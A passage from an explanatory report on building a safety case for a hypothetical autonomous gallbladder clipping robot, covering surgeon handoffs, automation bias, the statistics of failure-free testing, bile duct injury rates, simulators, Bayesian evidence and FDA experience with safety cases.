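Reporters classed 23 of the system errors as injuries and one as a death. Most stoppages therefore ended without a reported injury, which is encouraging for a design in which the device holds still and hands control to a surgeon. However, these surgeons were operating when the robot stopped, so they knew what each instrument was holding, whereas a surgeon who has been watching a model work may not know this.

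These percentages are shares of reports, not of operations. Manufacturers and distributors sent about 98% of the reports, and many incidents probably went unreported. The descriptions often lacked enough detail to establish a cause. The data are old, although *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still treats them as the most comprehensive available. The review also covers reports on gynaecological surgery from 2010 to 2020, in which instrument malfunctions mostly involved accessories rather than the robot.

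Studies that count every operation give a better idea of frequency. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covered 295 operations with the Senhance robot at two hospitals, and the robot malfunctioned in ten of them (3.4%). Surgeons abandoned the robot in only three operations, mostly because of difficult anatomy, so they must have recovered from at least seven of the malfunctions and kept using it.

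*Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) lists three large studies of robotic gallbladder removal in which surgeons switched to another technique in 0.8% to 1.9% of operations. At those rates, surgeons at a hospital that performs 200 of these operations a year would switch about two to four times. The hospital needs the instruments and staff for this whether or not a model controls the robot.

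### How well people supervise automation

There is very little direct evidence on how surgeons take over from a robot that operates by itself. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* notes that researchers rarely assess handoffs in this field. Nobody had to take over in the SRT-H experiment, so it provides no data on handoffs.

One experiment came close to testing a handover to a surgeon. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 people with driving licences, rather than surgeons, used a da Vinci surgical console to take over a simulated self-driving car. The researchers varied whether the alarm was true or false and whether another car was coming. They measured the drivers' awareness by pausing the simulation to ask questions, having the drivers rate themselves, and recording their performance. The drivers' results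 can't show how quickly a surgeon would recognise a misplaced clip, but a company could use the same methods with surgeons and a simulated gallbladder.

Driving studies suggest that 2 seconds may be optimistic. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), drivers took about 8 seconds on average to take over in each of two tasks. With a haptic interface, which communicates through touch, they took 4.4 seconds, so the design of the handoff can make a large difference. If surgeons also took 8 seconds, only 2 of the 10 seconds assumed for controlling bleeding would be left for the repair. However, researchers define takeover time in different ways, so results from different studies may not be directly comparable.

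Surgeons may also fail to notice an error. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, cite a 2003 analysis by Way and colleagues of 252 bile duct injuries from keyhole gallbladder removal. Way's team attributed 97% of the injuries mainly to misperception, not poor technique. The surgeons had cut the wrong duct because they mistook it for the right one. A surgeon supervising the clipping device sees similar images and could make the same mistake as the model.

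Automation can make this worse. In 2023, researchers in Cologne led by Thomas Dratsch asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Radiologists reading mammograms are less hurried than a surgeon watching an instrument approach a duct, so time pressure can't fully explain these errors.

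*Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, a 2023 review, describes surgeons who become immersed in the console and block out the rest of the room. Bedside staff can also disengage, because they have less to do when the surgeon controls more instruments. The clipping device would also reduce the surgeon's workload, so both the surgeon and the bedside team might be less alert when the robot stops.

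### Loss of skill

A surgeon who rarely places clips may get worse at it, but has to take over when the device can't handle a case. Suppose a surgeon removes 100 gallbladders a year and the device places the clips in 85 of those operations. The surgeon then clips only 15 by hand, mostly the inflamed or unusual ones that the operating domain excludes. Trainees might have to learn on difficult patients without first practising on easy ones.

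No hospital uses such a device, so nobody can measure this effect directly yet. The closest evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study, led by Krzysztof Budzyń, of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. But a supervising surgeon also needs to be able to notice things in a camera picture.

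The effect might be smaller for the clipping device because surgeons would still expose the duct and artery by hand, which requires identifying the anatomy. The company could ask surgeons to clip a set share of routine cases themselves and to practise takeovers on a simulator.

### Whether the surgeon counts as a safety measure

Jones and Bramstedt argue that a surgeon must be able to override or stop the robot at all times. Patients seem to want this too. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, an interview study, all participants expected their surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions. Having a surgeon there also makes practical sense, because a surgeon knows the patient's history, can recognise problems that no engineer foresaw, and can finish the operation without the robot.

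Hashimoto and colleagues point out that developers of surgical AI assume the surgeon will oversee it critically, and that cognitive biases can prevent this. Rare errors are also hard to watch for, because few people would stay alert through the years between them. If the model aims at the wrong duct in one of every 500 operations and a surgeon performs 50 a year (both assumed), that surgeon would see the error about once in ten years.

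A safety case shouldn't rely on a surgeon who merely watches, at least for hazards that develop in under a second. It can rely on a surgeon who approves each clip and cut while the robot waits, or who takes over from a stable safe state, provided the company has measured how often this works.

For approval, the company needs to know how often surgeons catch the model's actual errors. If they reject 80% of wrong targets, an error rate of one in 500 becomes one in 2,500. If they reject only 46%, roughly as the experienced radiologists did, it becomes about one in 900. Surgeons who see the model's choice first might soon approve without looking, because each operation needs eight approvals and the model is nearly always right. The company could catch more errors by asking surgeons to mark the duct before they see the model's choice, so that it can't influence them, and having the device stop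 if the two disagree.

### Remote supervision

Remote supervision tightens the time budget. Fong and colleagues report an international consensus that the total delay in remote surgery should be under 300 milliseconds, and ideally under 200. At an assumed 20 mm per second, 300 milliseconds adds 6 mm to the distance travelled before a surgeon's stop command takes effect. The surgeon's total of 1.1 seconds would allow 22 mm of travel. The robot also has to detect a lost connection and enter its safe state without instruction.

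The consensus covers surgeons who operate the robot remotely, but much of it would apply to supervising a model. It calls for a local surgeon who can perform the procedure or control bleeding, and for both teams to rehearse detaching the robot, converting to open surgery and handling a failed connection. For high-risk operations, the local surgeon should be in the room during the critical parts. Fong and colleagues rate the evidence for having a local surgeon as low-quality, although 92% of the expert panel supported having one.

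They define high risk as a more than 1.5% chance of major bleeding that requires a transfusion. In one database they cite, 2.0% of 233,945 patients had a transfusion with robotic gallbladder removal. Not every transfusion follows a major bleed, but the clipping device could count as high risk. Clipping and cutting would surely be critical parts of the operation, so a hospital would need a surgeon in the room whenever the model was controlling the device.

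### What usability testing has to show

Agler lists human factors testing, in which typical users try the device in realistic conditions, among the ways to reduce the risks of autonomy. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (May 2026) sets out which results to include in a submission, depending on risk. The consultancy Emergo by UL says the agency expects companies to identify critical tasks, reduce the risks of use through design as far as possible, and test with representative users from each distinct group.

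For the clipping device, the critical tasks include approving a target, noticing a stop and taking control. The groups would include console surgeons and bedside staff, and the company should probably test surgeons with little robotic experience separately. The tests should cover at least the following:

- The model aims at the wrong duct without any alarm, after a long series of correct operations. Surgeons who expect an error in every session will look harder than they would in practice.
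- The device stops at each stage in the table of safe states, including halfway through closing a clip. Surgeons have to state correctly what each instrument is holding before they move it.
- Some alarms are false. Agler warns that users may reject automation they distrust, so the company should check whether surgeons start to ignore alarms or switch the device off.
- The robot loses power while gripping an artery, and the surgeon and bedside staff have to free the instrument and control the bleeding together.

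The company should report the slowest handoffs as well as the average. If handoffs take two seconds on average but one in 20 takes six, a safe state that lasts four seconds will end before the surgeon has control in at least 5% of them. The company would need a longer safe state or a faster handoff, and would have to repeat the test after changing either.

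## How much testing is enough

Usability tests with a few dozen surgeons can reveal a handoff that takes too long, but they are too small to show that an injury is rare. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly one or two of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. A clipping device could injure it five times as often and still complete 50 operations without an injury, so the company has to calculate how many trials it needs to support its claim.

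### The bound for trials without a failure

Suppose a device fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out every value that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

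p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This approximation is good for more than about 30 trials.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

SRT-H's eight successful gallbladders belong in the first row. They are compatible with a system that fails almost one time in three.

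A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the last row from 2,995 to about 4,740. To have a good chance of passing, the device must also have a true failure rate much lower than the one the company wants to prove. If its true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of doing so, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 13,000.

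The company has to define failure before it starts counting failures. If the device stops and hands over to the surgeon, it has failed to finish the task but may have harmed nobody. The company needs to count handovers separately from injuries, because a device could be safe if it hands over in 10% of operations, but not if it injures 10% of patients.

### How surgical tests break the assumptions

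The formula assumes that trials are independent and that they take place under the same conditions as real use.

Ten attempts on one gallbladder involve the same anatomy, so they are weaker evidence than one attempt on each of ten gallbladders. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per gallbladder and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the company runs 3,000 trials on 300 gallbladders and ρ is 0.5, the trials are worth only about 545 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. Trials on one robot in one laboratory are also alike in other ways, which this correction doesn't cover.

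Test conditions also differ from real use. A series of tests without a failure on healthy pig tissue puts an upper bound on the failure rate for that tissue, but testing more healthy pigs would not extend that bound to scarred human ducts.

A third problem arises if the company tests several versions of a model and reports the best one. A version that fails 20% of the time has a 17% chance of passing eight trials in a row. If the company tests five such versions, there is a 60% chance that at least one passes all eight. The company should therefore choose a version first and then test it on new cases.

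### How errors compound

SRT-H's procedure had 17 tasks. If a robot succeeds at each task 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it completes the whole procedure with probability 0.99^17, or 84%. At 95% per task, that probability falls to 42%. To complete 99.9% of procedures, the robot could fail each task only about once in 17,000 attempts.

Correction greatly improves these numbers. If the robot fails at 5% of tasks but recovers from nine in ten of those failures, its success rate per task is 99.5% and it completes 92% of procedures. This is why SRT-H could correct itself six times per operation and still finish all eight operations. But a robot can't recover from cutting the wrong duct, so the company should calculate the risk from irreversible steps without assuming that the robot can correct mistakes afterward.

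If errors are not independent, failed operations can be less or more common than a calculation that assumes independence would predict. A gallbladder that is difficult to remove may cause several errors at once, which concentrates failures in fewer operations. But one error can also make the next more likely, as probably happened in GR00T-H's suturing trials, so the company also needs to test the whole task from start to finish.

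### How often surgeons injure the bile duct

*Contemporary Outcomes of Cholecystectomy* (2026) analysed insurance claims for 516,372 Medicare patients who had keyhole gallbladder removal in hospital between 2011 and 2021. The rate of bile duct injury, adjusted for patients' risks, fell from 0.19% to 0.12%. To show with 95% confidence that the clipping device's rate is below 0.12%, the company would need 2,495 trials without an injury.

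Other sources give very different rates, partly because they count different injuries. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) counts Medicare patients who needed an operation to repair the duct within a year. *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (STITCHES, 2026) covers only injuries that staff recognised during the same hospital stay. *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (American College of Surgeons, 2026) summarises a study of Mayo Clinic hospitals that graded injuries on a scale that includes minor bile leaks. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review, separates major injuries from minor ones and planned operations from emergencies. In the table, "laparoscopic" means keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments.

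| Source | Operations | Injury rate | Injury-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STITCHES | Robotic, Texas | 0.027% | 11,094 |
| STITCHES | Laparoscopic, Texas | 0.079% | 3,791 |
| *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* | Planned laparoscopic, major injuries | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| *Contemporary Outcomes of Cholecystectomy* | Both kinds, Medicare, 2021 | 0.12% | 2,495 |
| Mullens and colleagues | Laparoscopic, Medicare | 0.23% | 1,301 |
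| Mullens and colleagues | Robotic, Medicare | 0.72% | 415 |
| American College of Surgeons | Robotic, Mayo Clinic | 0.65% | 460 |
| American College of Surgeons | Laparoscopic, Mayo Clinic | 1.02% | 293 |

A company could cut its testing from thousands of trials to hundreds just by choosing a convenient comparison rate. A reviewer should therefore check that the company looks for the same injuries as the source of that rate did, and for at least as long after the operation. The Texas rates are especially uncertain because they come from only 20 injuries in 32,740 operations.

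The sources also disagree about whether robots make injuries more or less likely. Mullens and colleagues found about three times as many injuries with robots at every level of patient risk, and suggest that surgeons still learning to use the robots may be one reason. The Mayo Clinic study, which adjusted for surgeons' experience, found fewer injuries with robots.

### The average surgeon, the best surgeon or no operation

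The natural comparison for approval is the average surgeon operating on similar patients. About 90% of the Medicare patients in 2021 had unplanned admissions, whereas the clipping device would treat planned patients without acute inflammation. Mullens and colleagues put the laparoscopic injury rate at 0.15% in the lowest-risk third of patients and 0.33% in the highest. A device that only matched the overall average on low-risk patients would be worse than the surgeons it replaced. The device's injury rate must also be below the limit for the whole operation, because the surgeon can injure the duct while exposing it, before the device starts.

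The clipping device should also be compared with ordinary laparoscopic surgery. *Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more* (Painter, 2026) reports that, among surgeons proficient in both techniques, the robot's advantage was concentrated in difficult cases and heavier patients. In easier cases with leaner patients, the robot cost more and outcomes were no better. The device's operating domain consists mostly of easier cases, so outperforming robotic surgery wouldn't by itself establish much benefit.

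Nobody can identify the best surgeons from their injury rates, even though patients might reasonably want the device to match those surgeons, particularly if one of them is at the console. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* cites an estimate that a third to a half of surgeons in the United States and British Columbia have caused a major bile duct injury, typically one or two each. Even a surgeon with 1,000 operations and no injuries could have a true rate of 0.3%. A pass mark based on individual surgeons would mostly reflect chance, but the company could use results from experienced hospitals as a target.

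Comparing a robot with no operation makes sense if the robot is meant for places without surgeons. This comparison would set a much lower standard, because an untreated patient may be in danger too. It doesn't apply to the clipping device, because a trained surgeon has to expose the duct before the device can start.

Comparing the device directly with surgeons would require a very large trial. Suppose both have an injury rate of 0.12%, and the company wants to rule out a rate twice as high for the device. With the usual one-sided 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success, it would need about 10,300 patients in each group. Companies are unlikely to run a trial that large before selling a device.

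### Dividing the claim into smaller ones

The company can reduce the number of trials by separately testing the steps that lead to an injury. Suppose a bile duct injury happens only if the model chooses the wrong structure and the surgeon then approves it. If the model chooses correctly in 299 independent trials, the company can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 1%. If surgeons reject all of 29 wrong choices, the company can be 95% confident that they approve fewer than 10%. Multiplying the two limits gives an injury rate below 0.1% from 328 trials, instead of the 2,995 needed to test the injury rate directly. The confidence in this result is lower, at least 90%, because either limit could be wrong.

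This shortcut works only if the 29 wrong choices resemble the errors the model would make in patients, and collecting enough of them may take thousands of recorded scenes. The calculation also leaves out injuries that happen another way, such as an instrument tearing the duct. Even so, the shortcut is probably the most realistic way to support a claim about rare injuries before the device is sold.

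### The order of tests

Each kind of test below exposes faults that the earlier ones can't, usually at greater cost or risk. A phantom is an artificial model of an organ, and ex vivo tests use tissue outside the body.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open | When to stop and fix the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Gross errors, and which versions deserve a physical test | True failure rates | The model reaches for unmarked structures in ordinary scenes |
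| Phantom | Speed, timing and stopping on the real robot | Behaviour on tissue | Any stop or speed limit fails |
| Ex vivo | Recognition and handling of real tissue | Bleeding, breathing and delayed harm | A clip closes on the wrong structure |
| Live animal | Whether clips hold against blood pressure, and harm over several days | Human anatomy and disease | A clip slips or an unexplained injury appears |
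| Silent running beside a surgeon | How often the model chooses wrongly in real patients | Effects of the model's own movements | Wrong choices exceed the limit set beforehand |
| Supervised first patients | Whether surgeon, model and robot work together | Rare injuries | A clip closes on an unmarked structure |

Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports that Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder removal on a live pig. The demonstration shows that the task is possible, but the company would still need to operate on enough animals to estimate how often it goes wrong.

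Silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, is the cheapest way to collect large numbers of human cases. Fifteen hospitals that each perform 200 operations a year could supply 3,000 cases annually. But silent running scores the model against the surgeon's choice, which can be wrong. *Journal review in minimally invasive surgery robotic cholecystectomy and bile duct injury*, from the surgeons' podcast Behind the Knife, discusses a set of injuries of which surgeons noticed only 6% early enough to limit the damage. If the model and the surgeon both choose the wrong duct, the case counts as a success. The company should therefore also follow up the patients and have other surgeons review a sample of the cases in which the model and the surgeon agreed.

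The company needs to write a stopping rule before it treats the first patients. Suppose it accepts a surgeon stepping in during 5% of operations, and plans to halt the study if this happens in at least three of the first ten. A device that meets the 5% target would trigger the rule only about 1% of the time. A much worse device, one that needs intervention in 30% of operations, would trigger it 62% of the time. Ten patients can therefore reveal a very bad device, but finishing those operations without a halt doesn't confirm that the device is good. One event as serious as a clip on the wrong duct is enough to halt the study.

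### Cases near the edge of the operating domain

Random sampling produces mostly easy cases, so the company also has to choose difficult ones. *Outcomes of Complex Iatrogenic Biliary Tract Injuries* lists risk factors for duct injury, including unusual anatomy, inflammation, severe obesity, earlier surgery, liver disease and unexpected bleeding. The clipping device's operating domain excludes some of these, but mild inflammation and obesity can still occur within it.

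The company should test the device on both sides of each limit. The assumed domain requires at least 10 mm of cleared duct and a stop when tissue moves more than 5 mm. The device should therefore work with 11 mm of cleared duct and not start with 9 mm. It should continue after 4 mm of movement and stop after 6 mm. A device that works well outside a limit still fails the test, because it didn't detect that it had left its domain.

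Combinations of conditions matter too, since glare may be harmless unless the patient also has fatty tissue over the duct. Nobody can test every combination, but for ten features with three values each, fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from different features. These tests could still miss faults that occur only when three conditions are present together.

The company should report results from deliberately chosen cases separately from results from random ones, and weight the two groups by how common each kind of patient is. If it deliberately makes half its trials difficult and pools all the results, the combined failure rate won't reflect the rate in any real hospital.

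### How well learned simulators predict real results

Ordinary simulators use physical rules to calculate how objects move, which is hard to do for soft, wet tissue. A learned simulator, or world model, is a video model trained on recordings of surgery. Given a picture and a series of movement commands, it generates the pictures that would probably follow. A policy can then operate inside the generated video.

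Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, measured how well simulated trials match real ones. They tested six policies, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each of three VLAs, on four suturing tasks with a real da Vinci research robot, running each policy ten times per task. They then started the simulator from the first image of each real trial and ran the same policy in it. A second model classified each generated video as a success or failure.

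Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.756, but the simulated rates were 15 percentage points too high on average. The simulated video sometimes showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. When people judged the videos, success rates were 32.5 points too high for a simulator trained without failed attempts and 14 points too high for one trained with them.

The researchers also simulated three steps of SRT-H's gallbladder procedure, using a version of the policy with only one camera. The policy placed clips or cut the duct successfully in eight of nine simulated trials and seven of nine real ones. Nine trials are too few to show how closely the simulated and real success rates match, because seven successes in nine are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 97%. The gallbladder recordings also contained successes and recoveries but no outright failures,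 the same gap that made the suturing simulator overestimate success so much.

Nelson and colleagues built a broader simulator from the Open-H data, covering nine kinds of robot. They replayed recorded movements in the simulator and compared the generated images with the real video, pixel by pixel, for about seven seconds. The match was worse on tissue than on practice pads. This test can't show whether success in the simulator predicts success in reality, and the researchers note that it doesn't measure whether instruments appear in the right place.

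A faster simulator based on that model does have such results. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues, 2026) used the same suturing tasks and found an overall correlation of 0.696.

| Task | Correlation between simulated and real success |
|---|---|
| Throwing the needle | 0.77 |
| Picking up the needle | 0.67 |
| Tying a knot | −0.24 |
| Handing over the needle | −0.39 |

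In the last two tasks, policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. Each correlation comes from only six policies, so none of the four is statistically distinguishable from zero. The overall figure may partly reflect that some tasks are harder than others both in simulation and on the robot, and knowing that a task is harder does little to predict whether a particular policy is safe. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues trace the worst results to overlapping thin structures, such as a thread crossing itself. A cystic duct lying across an artery could cause similar problems.

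Unberath's team at Johns Hopkins makes a three-dimensional replica of an operating room from recordings, tries many variations of a task in it, and then runs a chosen version on a physical robot in a mock operating room. In the example Health Data Management describes, a humanoid robot cleared away bottles after a procedure. The physical test is worth copying because it can expose conditions that the simulation left out, but clearing bottles provides no evidence about how well a simulator predicts how tissue behaves.

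### Whether simulation can replace animals or patients

The best argument for replacing animal trials with simulation is the number of trials it allows. A company can't realistically operate on 3,000 live pigs, and many people would object if it tried. The fast simulator generates about 160 pictures per second, or 16 times real speed, so one computer could in principle run 3,000 one-minute trials in about three hours if the policy kept up. Simulation can also repeat a scene with only one thing changed, and include emergencies that nobody could ethically cause in a patient. Healthy animals are also imperfect substitutes for patients.

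Running more simulated trials reduces only random error. If a simulator overstates success by 15 points, a policy that fails one time in five will appear to fail one time in 20, however many trials the company runs. A simulator with an error that large is useless for proving an injury rate of 0.1%. The simulator and the policy may also have learned from the same recordings, in which case both will lack any rare anatomy that the recordings lack. A video of a surgical clip staying in place for a minute is also no evidence that the clip will hold for a week.

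Simulation can reasonably replace animals for choosing between versions of a model. Nelson and colleagues used Cosmos-Surg-dVRK to decide which versions of GR00T-H to test on a physical robot. Simulation could also replace further tests for a specific failure once the company has shown, in paired trials with deliberately flawed policies, that the simulator reproduces that failure. No published result comes close to justifying simulation as a replacement for live-animal tests of bleeding and clip security, or for the first supervised use in patients.

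### Combining earlier evidence with Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods let a company combine thousands of earlier tests with results from its first patients. The company uses the earlier tests to set a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the new trials, and then updates it with the new results. If every rate is equally plausible at first, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), almost the same as the earlier formula.

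Earlier tests can count as extra trials, each weighted below 1 because conditions were different. Suppose the company has 10,000 simulated trials, 300 ex vivo trials and 50 patients, all without an injury.

| Weight of a simulated trial | Weight of an ex vivo trial | Equivalent number of patients | Upper limit on injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,350 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 210 | 1.4% |
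| 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.7% |

The same results support limits that differ by a factor of almost 200, depending on the chosen weights. The company should justify the weights with evidence, such as how well ex vivo results predicted live-animal results for earlier versions, and fix them before it sees the patient data. Low weights make the estimate less certain but don't remove bias, because a simulated success still counts in the device's favour. If a simulator can't show the relevant failure, its results should have a weight of zero.

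A heavy prior can also obscure a warning sign in the patient results. If one of the 50 patients had a bile duct injury, the limit in the first row would rise only from 0.03% to 0.05%, still well below the surgeons' 0.12%. Yet if the true rate were 0.03%, the chance of seeing an injury among 50 patients would be only about 1 in 70. A much more likely explanation is that the simulated trials were wrong. Some Bayesian designs help by giving earlier evidence less weight when new results conflict with it, but 50 patients will rarely reveal a conflict about rare injuries. The company should also report the limit calculated from the patients alone, so that a reviewer can see how much of the claim depends on the prior.

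## Writing the safety argument and testing it for gaps

A safety case has to explain why the test results support its claim. The maker of the clipping device has to connect results from tissue, animals, recorded operations and usability sessions to one claim about patients, clearly enough that a reviewer can find the weak connections.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Many companies draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a separate symbol for each part:

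- A goal is a claim, such as "the scissors never close on an unclipped artery".
- A strategy explains how the writer has split a goal into smaller ones, for example one for each way a clip might be missing.
- A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- Contexts, assumptions and justifications attach to goals and strategies. If the scissors goal assumes that the clip counter works, the diagram has to show that.

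The writer can mark a goal as undeveloped to show that the argument for it is unfinished. A small black square on a link, called an assurance claim point, refers the reader to a separate argument for trusting that link. For example, a square on the link to the hazard list might refer to an explanation of how the analysts compiled the list.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The notation makes an argument easier to inspect, but the argument can still be unsound. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI safety case template, in a similar notation, that placed evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence was enough.

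Writers can also reuse an argument as a pattern with blanks to fill in. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) warns that this saves effort but can be dangerous if the pattern doesn't fit the new system. For example, a pattern written for a car might assume that stopping is safe, but stopping a surgical clip applier isn't always safe.

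### AMLAS for the learned model

GSN doesn't tell a company what evidence to collect. AMLAS, a method for the assurance of machine learning in autonomous systems, does this for a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson and colleagues explain its six stages with a model that finds stop signs for a self-driving car:

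1. Scope the model's job. The safety engineers require it to detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of camera frames within 80 metres.
2. Turn this into requirements that developers can train and test against. Here the model needs a score of at least 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, including in rain, fog and glare.
3. Justify the data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way the developers trained it.
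5. Verify the model independently of its development.
6. Test it on the final hardware and monitor it in use. A version compressed for a small computer may perform worse than the one the developers tested.

Each stage of AMLAS has its own argument pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an AMLAS safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

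Habli and colleagues describe a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that recommended doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in dose can be dangerous, and the policy recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers traced this hazard to the training objective, which is the kind of link AMLAS is meant to establish. They added a penalty for large changes and gave the model information about how the dose was changing. After retraining, the figure fell to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so a device that delivered these doses itself would also need a limit on dose changes that is enforced outside the model.

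### SACE and the BIG argument

SACE covers the autonomous system as a whole and uses AMLAS for its learned components. Its eight stages begin with the operating context and hazards and go on to design, behaviour outside that context, and verification. They centre on a safe operating concept, which specifies what the system must do, and must avoid doing, to control its hazards. For the clipping device, it might require the scissors to stay locked until a separate check has found the clips.

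The engineers then turn each line into requirements for particular components. They must also look for failures that their own design introduces, such as a scissors lock that jams when the surgeon needs to cut. Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", so SACE doesn't include an acceptable injury rate.

The BIG argument (short for balanced, integrated and grounded) connects these methods. At the top, an ethical argument covers who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. Below it are the system argument, based on SACE, and an argument for each AI model. A model trained for one purpose gets an AMLAS argument, which can link to another argument for the general-purpose model it was built on. Here, the AMLAS argument would cover the fine-tuned clipping model, and the linked argument would cover the purchased VLA.

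The general-purpose part is the least developed. Its pattern is to argue, for each capability, either that it can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that some control reduces the risk. Habli and colleagues say research on such arguments is at an early stage and nobody has yet scrutinised them independently. Most of this work concerns dangers such as help with weapons, so it offers little guidance on whether a model can recognise a bile duct. The company could still use the pattern to list what the VLA can do besides clipping, such as burning or sewing, and to show what prevents each during the operation.

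### The 2026 templates

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts their claims, arguments and evidence into types. It then combines these types into four patterns for problems that older safety cases handle badly.

| Pattern | Possible use for the clipping device |
|---|---|
| Testing keeps revealing new hazards | Record each new failure, its likely cause, the fix and the retest |
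| No absolute standard exists | Argue that injuries are no more common than with surgeons |
| The system keeps changing | Compare each new version with the last before release |
| Several numerical limits apply | Set limits for injuries, handoffs and delays, and explain which takes priority |

The types help writers word a claim. "The device is safe", "the device is at least as safe as a surgeon" and "the device is safe within its operating domain" need different evidence, and a careless writer can switch from one to another.

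Some of the sample arguments would be poor guides for a surgical safety case. In one, a new language model counts as safe because it matches older versions on safety benchmarks. In another, a system is acceptable because it follows a recognised framework. A reviewer couldn't learn from either argument how often a device clips the wrong duct. The case study for these templates is software that evaluates government tenders, so it doesn't test them on a machine that can injure someone.

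### What happened when the FDA asked for safety cases

The FDA has tried safety cases on one kind of device, the infusion pump, which delivers fluids and drugs into a patient. FDA (2014) explains that manufacturers could have corrected many of the pumps' design problems during verification and validation. A technical note from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2009) had already worked through an example safety case for a pump when the agency published draft guidance in April 2010 asking for a safety case with each new or modified pump.

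In August 2010, The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reported the FDA's view that manufacturers' first attempts at assurance cases for infusion pumps had not been particularly successful. Richard Chapman, who headed the FDA branch that reviewed the pumps, also said that preparing the cases was slowing submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

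FDA ran a pilot with 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. Its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions but withdrew fewer submissions, and that the agency cleared more pumps. FDA's own review time didn't change significantly.

In December 2014, FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* finalized the agency's request for safety cases. RAPS reported that each newly developed pump needs its own safety case, as does any modified pump that doesn't yet have one. AAMI's *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019) gives industry guidance on writing safety cases and includes a detailed hypothetical example.

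The pilot shows that device companies can write safety cases and that FDA reviewers can work with them, but not that pumps became safer, because the reported results cover clearances, withdrawals and delays, not patient outcomes. Companies may also have done better simply because they had learned what the agency wanted.

The maker of the clipping device should expect its first attempt to fail too, and could take an outline to its pre-submission meeting. It should also expect to write more than a pump maker, because the clipping device is riskier, more complex and less familiar than most pumps. The argument should match the device's risk, its complexity and how familiar its risks are, according to the guidance's definition, which Chapman (2015) quotes in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*.

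### The argument for the clipping device

Here is a shortened safety case for selling the clipping device. Every figure and every test result in it is assumed.

- **Top claim:** in planned operations within its operating domain, the device injures the main bile duct in fewer than one of 2,000 patients, and its other risks are below limits set before testing.
  - **Context:** the stated intended use and operating domain; one fixed version of the model, robot software, camera and instruments; a trained surgeon who marks both structures and approves each clip and cut.
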